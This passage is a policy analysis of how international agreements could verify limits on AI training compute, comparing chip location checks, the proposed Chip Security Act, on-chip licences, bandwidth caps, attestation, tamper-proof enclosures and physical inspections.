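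Even an honest, accurate reply only places a chip in a region, while the 16-chip rule applies to buildings. A position accurate to 50 km can't show whether 17 chips share a room or are spread among 17 offices. IAPS considers the method impractical for finding large clusters if the error is more than several kilometers. Putting many servers in each city might narrow the position to a single data center, but the network would cost more and have more points to defend.

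A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The chip's reply to a location check would look the same in both cases.

A new American export rule depends on this difference. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued new controls on advanced chips and on some foreign data centers that offer remote access to computing power, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Since 19 November, according to another law firm, Morrison Foerster, exporters have needed licences for advanced chips used in data centers that supply significant computing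 power to Chinese companies. Previously, a Chinese developer could rent chips abroad without importing any.

A data center in Malaysia could rent thousands of chips to a Chinese company without the required licence, and every chip would still pass the location check because it is at the location listed in the export papers. To find the violation, a regulator would need the data center's customer records and a way to tell whether the named customer is a front for someone else. Avellar and Grunewald, who wrote before the rule came out, suggest checking customers' identities and auditing how much computing each customer receives. They rate both measures as only moderately effective.

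Location checks also leave a gap in enforcing a compute limit, because a developer can train a forbidden model on chips that are exactly where it declared them. The checks can take over some of the inspectors' work of tracking known chips, but they do almost nothing to show what the chips are computing. Scher and Thiergart expect location to matter less as controls improve. They argue that if a chip came in a tamper-proof case with a secure processor that enforced the limits, the verifier wouldn't need to know where it was.

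### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require checks on exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and its authors have rewritten it several times since. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 covers software, firmware and hardware mechanisms, and also physical ones such as periodic audits at the customer's site. The options in an earlier draft, U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), show how broad the idea is:

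- periodic on-site audits or inventories
- periodic certification by an American company, or its subsidiary, that it still controls the chips and can account for all of them
- timed replies to a trusted server, using secure software or firmware
- other mechanisms that the Secretary of Commerce approves

One mechanism is enough, so if the Commerce Department chose audits, no chip would ever have to answer a timing server.

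The March text would give the department up to one year after enactment to require a mechanism for covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether a chip has reached a forbidden destination, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

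Rehman objects that the year this text allows is too long, though the department could move sooner. She also objects that "periodic" audits needn't be surprise audits, so a dishonest owner might have time to put things in order before the inspectors arrived. The second objection is more serious, since the department could satisfy the Act with audits alone.

The wording has also moved away from location. An August 2025 draft would have required a mechanism that "permits location verification" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The March 2026 text calls for verification of whether a chip has been diverted. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered the Act as an amendment to the House defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The amendment opens with an assessment of mechanisms for finding out whether a chip has been illegally "diverted or accessed". The word "accessed" could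 cover remote use, which timed replies can't detect.

The Act's route into law is the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By July 2026, Senate negotiators planned to attach the Act and two other chip bills to it, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed the chip measures for the first time, as Political Wire reported in *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, and the leaders of both chambers had already agreed to include the three bills. As of 4 December, the final text was due within days and Congress had not yet voted on it.

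### Is it feasible, and would it make chips less safe?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, doubts whether chip tracking is feasible and calls the requirements new and untested. But Representative Foster told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up in private conversations, the reaction of Nvidia's staff was "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put anything in writing, according to Newsroom America. Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this. Foster also wants the Act to pass, so his account doesn't settle the question on its own.

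Nvidia's own product is better evidence that timing works on current chips when the owner cooperates. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips, and confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country the chips were in. Nvidia would not discuss whether it could stop smuggling. Customers choose whether to install the software, which estimates the country partly from how long messages take to reach Nvidia's servers, according to TechInformed. A smuggler wouldn't install it, so a mandatory check would have to be part of the firmware. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, supporters of the checks argue that a firmware update would be enough, because the chips already have the hardware they need to communicate.

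The industry's objection is therefore weak for newer chips that have a secure enclave, stronger for older chips, and strongest against any promise that the check would withstand a determined state. It gives little reason to reject the Act, which would require only what is feasible and would accept audits instead.

The association also argues that rushing to require "complex, costly, and unproven" features could damage trust in American chips. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that other companies signed a letter in favor of the Act. One of them, GeoComply, sells location checks and would presumably gain business from it. The worry about trust is still reasonable. Nvidia denies having the back doors that China's regulator summoned it to discuss, but foreign buyers might distrust its chips even though Congress asked only for a location.

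Supporters answer that the American government wouldn't receive a live feed. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backs the Act, says companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The Fund rejects comparisons with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for American law enforcement to read messages. The Fund is right to distinguish the two, since a signed reply to a random number doesn't expose the owner's data. But the distinction may not reassure a Chinese buyer, who would have to trust an American company to hold the location data and to send nothing else through the same firmware.

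Dalton of R Street, a Washington think tank that favors limited government, makes a more technical objection. He argues that the checks would create two new targets for hackers. The first is the secure enclave, which is designed to protect a customer's data even from the data center's operator. If the enclave also has to communicate with outside servers, he writes, an attacker might get in by the same path. The second is the network of timing servers, which he says could number from 39 to 500. Attackers could flood the servers with traffic to disable them or tamper with the delays. Dalton adds that smugglers could keep chips in border areas, where the location estimate is too imprecise to show which country they are in.

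Software experts told Reuters that location checks need not weaken a chip's security, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. The design can reduce the first danger because the enclave only has to sign a short number, and ordinary software on the owner's machine can carry the messages, so the enclave may not need its own internet connection. The new firmware could still contain a flaw, which could affect every chip that received the update. Independent engineers would need to examine the code before it went into millions of chips.

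The harm from an attack on the servers depends on what happens when a chip misses a check. If the owner only gets a letter asking for an explanation, the attack causes delay and paperwork, but if the chip stops working, the same attack could shut down hospitals and cloud companies that have done nothing wrong. Nothing in the March text that Rehman quotes would make a chip stop. Foster says he will introduce a stricter bill in the new year, though. Under it, advanced chips would need a licence to operate, and the system would verify the licence before a chip could connect.

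## The case for checking chips where they are: licences, usage limits and attestation

The licences in Representative Foster's planned bill are one of several on-chip controls that, unlike a location check, act on what a chip does. Other controls slow the links between chips or produce signed evidence of the code a chip ran.

### Operating licences

A regulator can't reliably switch off a distant chip by sending it an order, because the owner controls its connections and can block the message. With an operating licence, the chip stops working unless it keeps receiving new permission, so an owner who blocks messages only loses the use of the chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version that chip makers could add to existing chips with a firmware update. Petrie calls it offline licensing because the chip needs no internet connection. The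 owner of an isolated data center could email the chips' identity numbers to the regulator and load the licences by hand.

Each licence is a small file containing the identity number of one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor's work. The regulator signs the file with its secret signing key. The firmware contains the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one. The chip then goes through four steps:

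1. As it starts, the chip confirms that its maker signed the firmware and that the version isn't older than a minimum recorded in permanent memory. This stops the owner from going back to firmware without the licence check.
2. The firmware looks for a licence with the chip's own identity number, a valid signature and a licence number higher than any it has used before.
3. It records the new number permanently, so that the owner can't use the same file twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
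4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence. If there isn't one, it shows an error message and does no more computing.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. At full speed, an H100 runs about 2 billion cycles a second, so the licence would last about six days. Stolen chips would stop within that time, and smugglers would have to keep lying to the regulator to get new licences. According to Nvidia's documentation, the H100 can already verify its firmware and block older versions. Petrie estimated that a chip maker could build a proof of concept in three months and deploy the system within a year.

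The safest place to record used licences is a set of microscopic fuses that the chip can burn but never restore, though Petrie thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip has 100 and burns one per licence, six-day licences would use them up in less than two years. With monthly licences the fuses would last eight years, but if the regulator refused a renewal, 10,000 chips with a fresh month's allowance could still do about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than was used to train GPT-4. Petrie's alternative is for the chip to produce a random request each time it starts, which the regulator signs. The chip then doesn't have to store a record of old licences, but the owner has to contact the regulator after every restart.

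MIRI's objection to firmware controls, that an owner can decline the update, applies here too. Petrie suggests that governments could require the update by law or make it a condition for buying more chips. That would give them influence over a company that depends on American chips, but much less over a state preparing to break a treaty. A state could also attack the chip itself. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how a voltage spike at the right moment during start-up can make a failed signature check pass on a chip without protection against it. Petrie argues that such attacks are hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

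New hardware could make licence checks even harder to bypass. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a later design by Petrie that spreads the check across thousands of tiny circuits, each able to disable a different part of the chip. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) that MIRI used for its estimates, describes a single security module that blocks the chip unless its firmware and licence are both current. CNAS notes that similar features are already common, such as those Apple uses to keep unauthorised apps off iPhones. CNAS recommends starting with firmware licences on chips exported to places where smuggling is likely, then adding enclosures that reveal tampering to inspectors, and only later relying on enclosures that resist tampering without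 inspections.

### Limits in time and limits in amount

Petrie counts clock cycles because they approximate running time and he only wants to turn chips on or off. But a chip uses cycles at the same rate whether it is training a model or answering a chatbot's users. Under his six-day licences, 2,000 H100s could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run before any needed a renewal, on the assumptions about speed that MIRI uses for its 16-chip rule.

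*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes giving each chip a FLOP budget. When the budget ran out, the chip would shut down or slow severely until an outside authority renewed the budget. Counting FLOP is closer to what a treaty limits, but the budgets of many chips add up. To keep a site with 10,000 chips from reaching 10^24 FLOP between renewals, a regulator could give each chip no more than 10^20 FLOP, which it would use up in about 28 hours. The regulator would have to renew the licences almost daily, and would still have to find out each time whether the new work continued the old.

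A licence can also expire on a fixed date. The regulator then knows the longest a chip could keep running after it refuses a renewal, and the owner can't save the licence for later. With limits in cycles or FLOP, an owner could collect licences while the chips sat idle and use them after leaving the agreement. Petrie would have regulators ask for signed proof that a chip had used its old licences before issuing more. Expiry dates need a clock inside the chip that the owner can't turn back. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, combines a budget and an expiry date in one signed licence. For a compute limit, the combination seems better than either part alone.

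What happens when a licence expires also matters. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, proposed in 2024 that an unlicensed chip should drop to 1% of its normal speed, Ansari reports. Intel already sells processors with extra features that customers unlock by licence, so the commercial model exists. If the regulator makes a mistake, slowing a chip does less damage than stopping it. But 10,000 slowed H100s would still have the computing power of 100 at full speed, enough to finish a 10^24 FLOP run in about four months if they could work together.

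Licences therefore work better as a sanction than as a way to measure chip use. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a regulator could renew them only after auditors had received evidence of how the chips had been used. The regulator would still need a source for that evidence, or a way to make large training runs impractical.

### Slowing the links between chips

A cap on data traffic between groups of chips would directly obstruct large training runs. The pods of 128 chips described earlier come from a calculation by Scher and Thiergart for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's model with 405 billion parameters. After each training step, a pod sends and receives an update for every parameter. At two bytes per parameter, that is about 810 gigabytes in each direction every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second.

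Users' questions and a language model's answers travel as tokens, which are word fragments. Llama's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify one. A busy pod might read 40,000 tokens a second, which is 85 kilobytes a second, about 1.5 million times less than the training traffic.

Developers can reduce the training traffic. In published experiments, pods have trained separately for about 100 steps before combining their results, and other methods have compressed the data about a hundredfold. Scher and Thiergart multiply the two reductions, which they admit is rough, and get 13 megabytes per second, still about 150 times what text generation needs. They suggest a cap of 125 kilobytes per second, which is enough for text generation but would slow even this reduced-traffic training run by a factor of about 100. A developer might instead split the model's layers among the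 pods, so that each pod passes on intermediate results. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such a run would process about 1,250 tokens per second under the cap, even with heavy compression, compared with 2.6 million per second for Llama's training.

Under the cap, copying Llama into a pod would also take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would let operators switch to a fast connection every 48 hours or so. A typical fast link could carry the whole model in 16 seconds, but pods could also use it to exchange training updates. Opening the fast link only for incoming data would make this much harder, because each pod would still have to send its updates over the slow one.

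The size of the pod determines which compute limits the method can enforce. A single pod of 128 H100s, as in Scher and Thiergart's example, could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three months, so it is too large to enforce the ban in the later treaty draft by Scher and colleagues. It would need about five years to match GPT-4's training compute and 250 years to reach the 10^27 FLOP limit in looser proposals. Pods of 16 would be small enough for the stricter treaty. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to hold Llama 405B, but would serve users less efficiently than a larger pod.

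Scher and Thiergart warn that bandwidth limits might also barely slow a developer that used most of its computing to have models write training material, because each pod could do that work behind a slow link. They also worry about hidden transmitters, since a radio link as fast as a 5G phone's could be enough for a distributed run. They suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. They still rate the method as highly feasible and expect it to take less than two years.

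### Chips that work only with one another

Kulp and colleagues propose building the restriction into the chips. In their "fixed set", a chip can exchange data quickly with a selected group of other chips and only slowly with any others. A company could buy a set for running models but couldn't merge several sets into a training cluster by changing the cables.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security once asked for comments on a similar idea, with a limit of 1 gigabyte per second on communication outside the group. That is 8,000 times Scher and Thiergart's cap and about 75 times what their economical training run would need. That limit might have hampered ordinary training methods, but it would do little to hinder a developer who used the newer ones.

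Petrie and Aarne describe a version that relies on encryption, so that a treaty body could change the groups later without replacing chips. The operator first declares which chips will communicate. A security processor attached to each chip requests approval, receives the public keys of the permitted partners and sends those partners an encrypted session key. It then uses the session key to encrypt everything that leaves the chip. A chip outside the group might receive the data but couldn't read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fastest links would take computing equal to about 3% of the chip's capacity, though special-purpose circuits could do the work instead.

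Ansari rates limits on external network equipment as achievable in the near term, but limits inside the chip as speculative, the lowest of four grades. The H100 already has fast links within a group of chips, but nobody has built an enforced limit that keeps connections outside the group slow. According to Ansari, Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt that this limit would be worth building, because distributed training is improving so quickly.

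### Proving what a chip ran

Attestation would let a developer show that a run stayed under the cap without handing over the model. When a chip starts, it checks its firmware and calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. It signs the hash with its secret key and sends it to the verifier, who compares it with the hash of the approved code. The H100 can do this as part of confidential computing, a set of features that protect a customer's code and data from the data center's operator.

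Verifying a training run requires a record of the code and data loaded during the run, as well as the code present at the start. Petrie and Aarne report that the companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security are developing software for this. In EQTY Lab's system, the processor's keys sign a record of the starting software, and a temporary key signs all the data and code that the developer loads afterwards. An auditor with the full logs can check them against the signatures. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a similar certificate for treaties. The operator would declare whether each job was training or inference, and where in the chip's memory it would keep the model's parameters and the data.

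To enforce a cap, the chips would also have to add up their work correctly. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each result carried only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the two chips together did only 3,000. Petrie and Aarne would therefore attach a ledger with a separate entry for each chip. Each chip keeps the highest figure it has received for every other chip, and the entries are added up only at the end. For a million chips the ledger would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes the chips exchange during training. The developer could then give the verifier a signed statement that the total was below the cap, without revealing the exact number.

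A developer could try to hide earlier training by saving a half-trained model and loading it later as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne propose that large amounts of outside data should need either an auditor's approval or a waiting period before the chips can use them. If the system capped each run at 10^26 FLOP and the waiting period was three months, a developer who restarted ten times to reach 10^27 FLOP would need at least two and a half years.

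An accurate record of one run doesn't rule out another, unrecorded run, so the verifier would still need a reliable count of the chips, as it does with an inspected site's register of work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes an attack in which an operator mixes chips that keep records with chips that don't. The suggested defence is for the record-keeping chips to check that every other chip in the cluster has a certificate from the verifier. That protects the cluster but doesn't address uncertified chips in a separate building.

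*Resourced Authority* notes that attestation also can't show whether the result of a computation was harmful. This matters less for a compute limit than for rules about misuse, because a limit depends only on quantities the chip can measure.

The technology is not ready for the scale of frontier training. In 2025, Nvidia's confidential computing worked only within a single server, and Petrie and Aarne noted that Nvidia didn't claim it could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. In April 2026, Ansari still named the lack of support for large clusters as the technology's main limitation, though his evidence on this point was a year old. He also cites repeated security failures in Intel's comparable technology for ordinary processors. Attestation produces evidence but doesn't stop a developer from running different software and producing no record, so a treaty would have to treat missing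 records as a violation.

Software can also guess what kind of work a chip is doing without the developer's cooperation. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signs such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work.

### A second processor in a sealed case

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would combine most of these controls in one device. David Dalrymple, a UK-based researcher known as "davidad", developed the idea, and ARIA, the British government's research agency for ambitious projects, commissioned a three-part study of it. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) requires that nobody can get around the check, even by sophisticated tampering, without permanently disabling the chip, and that the people in charge can change the rules without changing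 the hardware.

The design places a "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip, inside a sealed enclosure. In the version Petrie and Aarne prefer, all data and instructions pass through this processor on their way into and out of the chip, so it can monitor or block the work even if the AI chip can't be trusted. It could check the chip's arithmetic by recalculating a random sample of the results. The network card, which connects the chips to the rest of the data center, is a promising place for the guarantee processor because an outside company could make a replacement card. Amazon already fits its own network cards to Nvidia's NVL72 systems.

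The enclosure would contain sensors, such as a fine conducting mesh in the walls whose electrical resistance changes if someone drills through it. A battery would keep the sensors running when the power was off. If they detected tampering, the device would erase its secret keys so it could no longer sign reports. It could also destroy the AI chip with a surge of voltage. The enclosure would have to let out the heat from a chip that uses up to 1,200 watts without leaving an opening for an attacker's tools.

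Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe several ways to use the device. It could just report on compliance, or it could enforce a compute limit by blocking any operation that would take a model's total over the cap. An owner could also use it to make a binding commitment by accepting a rule for a fixed period, with no way to remove it early. Two rival states could then each commit on condition that the other did the same.

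Changing the rules would require signatures from an agreed number of parties, for example any five of seven governments. The device could require an update every three months and stop working without one. Petrie and colleagues also discuss a permanent minimum set of permitted uses, such as work on small clusters, which would remain available even if the licence expired. This would protect ordinary owners, but an error in the permanent rules would be very hard to correct.

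FlexHEG would stop more than any other single control, including large runs by an uncooperative owner. But a developer could still train several smaller models, each under the cap, and combine them into one system. Petrie and colleagues think such a system would perform worse than a single large model and that regulators could lower the cap to compensate. A developer could also move a finished model onto chips without the device and continue training it there.

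By 2025 the designers had dropped the idea that the devices could enforce the rules entirely on their own. Petrie and colleagues judged this probably infeasible, partly because nobody could justify enough trust in the hardware before people had used it widely. They expect early versions to need occasional physical inspections, and therefore a register of who owns the chips and where they are. This weakens the argument that on-chip controls could replace inspectors, at least at first. Their remaining advantage is that inspectors could visit less often and see less of the work.

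Petrie and Aarne wanted the devices ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. They estimated that an outside project would cost $10 million to $100 million and could lead to deployment in two to four years if the parts fitted existing chips easily. If chip makers had to build the device into new designs, the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier development. Petrie and Aarne mention one prototype, a meter that measures a chip's power use in fine detail. It could help to check an operator's claims, but it is a small part of the full design. The enclosure is probably the hardest part. They found only four devices on sale with the highest American security rating for tamper resistance, all built to protect secret keys rather than AI chips, and they think a hostile state could probably defeat the best enclosures available.

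### How ready the controls are in 2026

Ansari reviewed 20 controls and graded each from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The grade "requires R&D" means a control is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

| Control | Ansari's grade, April 2026 | What already exists |
|---|---|---|
| Licences that the hardware enforces | Requires R&D | Firmware checks on the H100; Intel's paid feature licences |
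| FLOP counting on the chip | Requires R&D | Counters on the H100, designed for finding faults in software |
| Bandwidth limits in network equipment | Near-term | Ordinary switches, cables and cameras |
| Bandwidth limits in the chip, including fixed sets | Speculative | Fast links within a group, but no enforced limit outside it |
| Attestation of workloads | Requires R&D | Confidential computing on a small scale |
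| FlexHEG reports on training | Requires R&D | A power-measuring prototype |

Ansari's main finding is that the controls a treaty would need most, such as FLOP counting on the chip, proof of how a model was trained and enforcement in hardware, are among the least developed. Most of the controls available now serve a government regulating companies on its own territory. The important exception is physical inspection, which he rates as deployable today and well suited to a treaty, in agreement with MIRI's argument for starting with inspectors.

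Ansari based his grades on a review of published work, not on tests, and chose the more cautious grade when his sources disagreed. Chip makers may have made unpublished progress. His grades also reflect the demands of a treaty, which explains why Petrie could call firmware licences feasible within a year while Ansari says that hardware-enforced licensing still needs research. Petrie's version would mainly have to stop smugglers, and his estimate still looks reasonable for that purpose, but it would be a poor basis for an agreement between the United States and China.

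Ansari argues that even a treaty wouldn't need perfect hardware. A state with a semiconductor laboratory could probably open and alter individual chips, but doing this to thousands would be too expensive. The hardware would therefore only have to preserve evidence of tampering for inspectors to find, as the IAEA's seals do at nuclear sites. He considers a flaw inserted during design or manufacturing more serious, because every chip of that type would have it.

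Ansari also warns that governments have limited time to install these controls. They can require the controls in all advanced chips only while a few companies make those chips, and China is investing heavily in its own industry. On the CNAS estimates he uses, developing the controls and replacing existing chips would take five and a half to eight years. If chip makers started at the beginning of 2027, most AI chips would not have the controls until sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

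## The case for combining the two

Inspectors could start work years before on-chip controls reached most chips, so a treaty could start with inspections and rely more on the hardware as it improves. MIRI, which wants chips gathered now, accepts that on-chip controls could eventually make gathering them unnecessary. On this view, governments can use both methods and need only decide how much of each to use and when.

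Relying only on gathering chips into inspected facilities also has a practical limit. According to *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), physically controlling data centers is the simplest way to govern AI computing, but commercial and strategic pressures often put chips in places with little oversight.

Koopmanschap and Barten assume from the start that the two approaches will be combined. In the regime they consider sufficient, every chip is in a monitored facility, and inspectors initially have continuous access. Cameras, meters, on-chip controls and reruns of declared work help to show what the chips are doing. They see these technical checks mainly as a way to avoid switching chips off. Better checks would let more permitted work continue, which would make governments more willing to sign an agreement.

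### Six layers of verification

Mauricio Baker of RAND and four colleagues work out a combination in more detail in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They give the verifier four jobs: confirm that declared work is what the operator says it is, confirm that it follows the rules, rule out undeclared work on known chips, and rule out large hidden clusters. They describe six "layers", each of which could in principle do all four jobs by itself.

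The on-chip layer relies on attestation. It could leave the smallest margin of error, because with every other layer verifiers have to infer from outside what a chip did. It also depends entirely on the chip maker, whom a rival government may not trust. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such features. Some flaws are in the hardware, where no update can fix them, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

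Two layers use separate devices. Network taps copy data as it travels between chips or servers, and physical sensors measure things like power use. The verifier can attach many of these devices without the chip maker's help, but the most thorough taps would require changes to parts the chip maker controls.

The remaining layers rely on people, and none of them needs the chip maker:

- **Whistleblowers.** OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini, so a large secret project would involve many potential witnesses. Because a government could intercept their messages, Baker and colleagues suggest that relevant employees regularly visit an office secured by the verifier. All visits would last equally long, so that nobody could tell who had reported something.
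- **Interviews.** The verifier asks employees about an agreed list of subjects and looks for contradictions.
- **National intelligence.** Spies, intercepted signals and hacking can work without the suspected country's cooperation.

A state could defeat the whistleblower programme and the interviews by confining a violation to a few loyal people, which will get easier as AI takes over more of the engineering. Still, the programme and the interviews make the technical layers harder to beat, because a state would need engineers to tamper with thousands of chips, and one of them might talk.

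If a cheat has a 30% chance of getting past each of three independent layers, the chance of getting past all three is 2.7%. The calculation fails if one flaw defeats several layers at once. A location check and an operating licence, for example, may both rely on the same firmware. Replacing that firmware could defeat both, though a power meter on the rack would keep working. The location check and the licence should therefore count as one layer.

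Extra layers of verification also help only with the jobs they cover. If the verifier has a 97% chance of catching a violation at a declared site but a 40% chance of finding a hidden cluster, a sensible cheater will build a hidden cluster. Baker and colleagues therefore judge a regime by the job it does worst. Koopmanschap and Barten think that job will be finding hidden chips, so governments could spend a lot on more checks at declared sites and gain very little.

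### Devices outside the chip

Devices outside the chip suit the millions of chips already in use, which lack controls that a rival would trust. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. A sensor or a network device can be much simpler. Both sides could watch it being made in an older factory, and each could take apart a random sample.

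A network tap can be as simple as a fiber splitter, a passive part that diverts some of the light in a cable to a second cable. In the design that Harack and colleagues describe, the verifier's equipment turns the copied traffic into a hash, the kind of short fingerprint used in attestation. The operator later loads the original data into a neutral data center that both governments built and guard. If the hashes match, the data is real, and the center can run compliance tests on it and release only the result.

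An operator might still smuggle information past the tap, for example by varying the timing of messages or hiding data in the labels that direct them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway that removes such hidden signals and needs no processor that both sides trust. A small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

How much a tap can record depends on where it is placed. Chips in the same server exchange terabytes per second over proprietary links, and tapping those links would mean redesigning them. Connections between servers are slower and easier to modify, but a tap there misses everything that happens inside a server. Even at 100 gigabytes per second, one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so Baker and colleagues expect taps to record random samples. Nobody has yet found a way to prove from such samples that a cluster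 ran only the declared program.

Power meters provide a cruder check. Suppose meters show that 1,000 chips were active for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, but the operator declares work that should have taken 500,000 chip-hours at efficient speeds. The unexplained 220,000 chip-hours are nearly four-fifths of what a 10^24 FLOP training run needs. The operator may be cheating or may have written slow software, since chips can run at anywhere from under 1% to about 90% of their theoretical speed. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier reduce false alarms by helping operators improve their efficiency.

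The operator has reason to fear that these devices are spying. Baker and colleagues propose using the same simple, published design in every country and physically limiting what each device can transmit. The verifier, who fears tampering, would seal the devices and inspect a random sample of the seals.

Estimates of how long this would take vary with what they include. Harack and colleagues think governments could design, build and deploy devices outside the chip after as little as several months of focused work, but new on-chip controls would take several years to reach a meaningful share of chips. However, they say rules on computing in data centers are not verifiable today and would be after five years of serious effort. The neutral data center, the analysis software and large-scale installation probably account for much of the difference. Baker and colleagues rank the layers by readiness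 instead of giving dates. In their ranking, methods that rely on people could start first, devices outside the chip would follow once researchers solved the open problems, and on-chip controls might take longest because insecure chips may need replacing.

*All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that developers have since mostly agreed on a minimum product, in which the verifier checks declared work using retrofitted devices and a small cluster that can send out very little data. Funding has been modest. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million, announced in 2025, for on-chip and related mechanisms.

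### Dividing the work by size, age or depth

Governments could divide the work by size, inspecting large clusters and tracking small ones remotely. Baker and colleagues limit their whole scheme to thousands of chips working for several months, partly to avoid intruding on small users. Three thousand H100s could do about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP in three months, slightly more than training GPT-4 took. A verifier who ignored anything smaller could help to enforce the looser limits that have been proposed, but not MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

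Governments could instead put existing chips in declared facilities and let new chips with controls go anywhere. The facilities would empty as the old chips wore out, and nobody would have to retrofit hardware that was never designed for it. But someone might find a flaw in the new controls after millions of the chips have spread around the world. Baker and colleagues propose having expert teams attack the designs before manufacturers adopt them. A cautious government might also keep the first generation of new chips under inspection, though that would mean a longer wait before new chips could go anywhere.

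Combining the two by depth means applying both methods to the same chips. Inspectors check that nobody has altered the hardware, and the hardware checks what the chips compute. The hardware then only has to reveal tampering rather than prevent it, the standard Ansari proposes for a treaty, and inspectors don't need to read the operator's code, which governments would most dislike showing them.

Attestation and physical inspection also fill gaps in each other's evidence. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, notes that attestation already lets a chip prove to outsiders that it is a real Nvidia chip. A dummy server with copied stickers couldn't do that. Attestation doesn't show which rack the chip is in, but an inspector on site can check.

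Of the three arrangements, depth has the most support from people who design verification systems. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a MIRI working paper, treats physical security and inspection as a prerequisite for its devices. Harack and colleagues make the same assumption for both their technical approaches, one based on confidential computing in existing chips and the other on network devices. They suggest running the two in parallel, so that a flaw in the chips wouldn't disable the network devices.

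### A country with 125,000 chips

Suppose a country has one site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, twenty sites with 1,000 each, and 5,000 loose chips in offices, hospitals and university labs. Half of the loose chips are new enough for location checks and operating licences. The treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Negotiators could combine all three arrangements:

| Group | Share of chips | What inspectors check | What reports remotely | What stays unwatched |
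|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site of 100,000 | 80% | Chips, seals, gates, taps and meters, with staff always present | Signed records of work, sent to the neutral data center | Work small enough to hide in the margin of error |
| Twenty sites of 1,000 | 16% | Chips, seals and device logs, on surprise visits | Chips' locations and software; one short daily message from each meter | Work at a site where someone has defeated the devices, until the next visit |
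| 2,500 older loose chips, moved into one declared site | 2% | The same as at the 1,000-chip sites | Daily meter messages | Chips that owners failed to hand in |
| 2,500 newer loose chips, left in place | 2% | A few chips, picked at random | Chips' locations and licence renewals | What the chips compute, and whether someone has gathered them nearby |

This limit is hard to enforce even at the large site, which has the most inspectors. If the checks left 1% of the site's computing time unexplained, that would be 24,000 chip-hours a day, enough for a forbidden run in 12 days. Inspectors would probably also have to slow the links between groups of chips so that the operator couldn't combine those hours in one run. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, the same 1% would take 32 years to add up to a violation.

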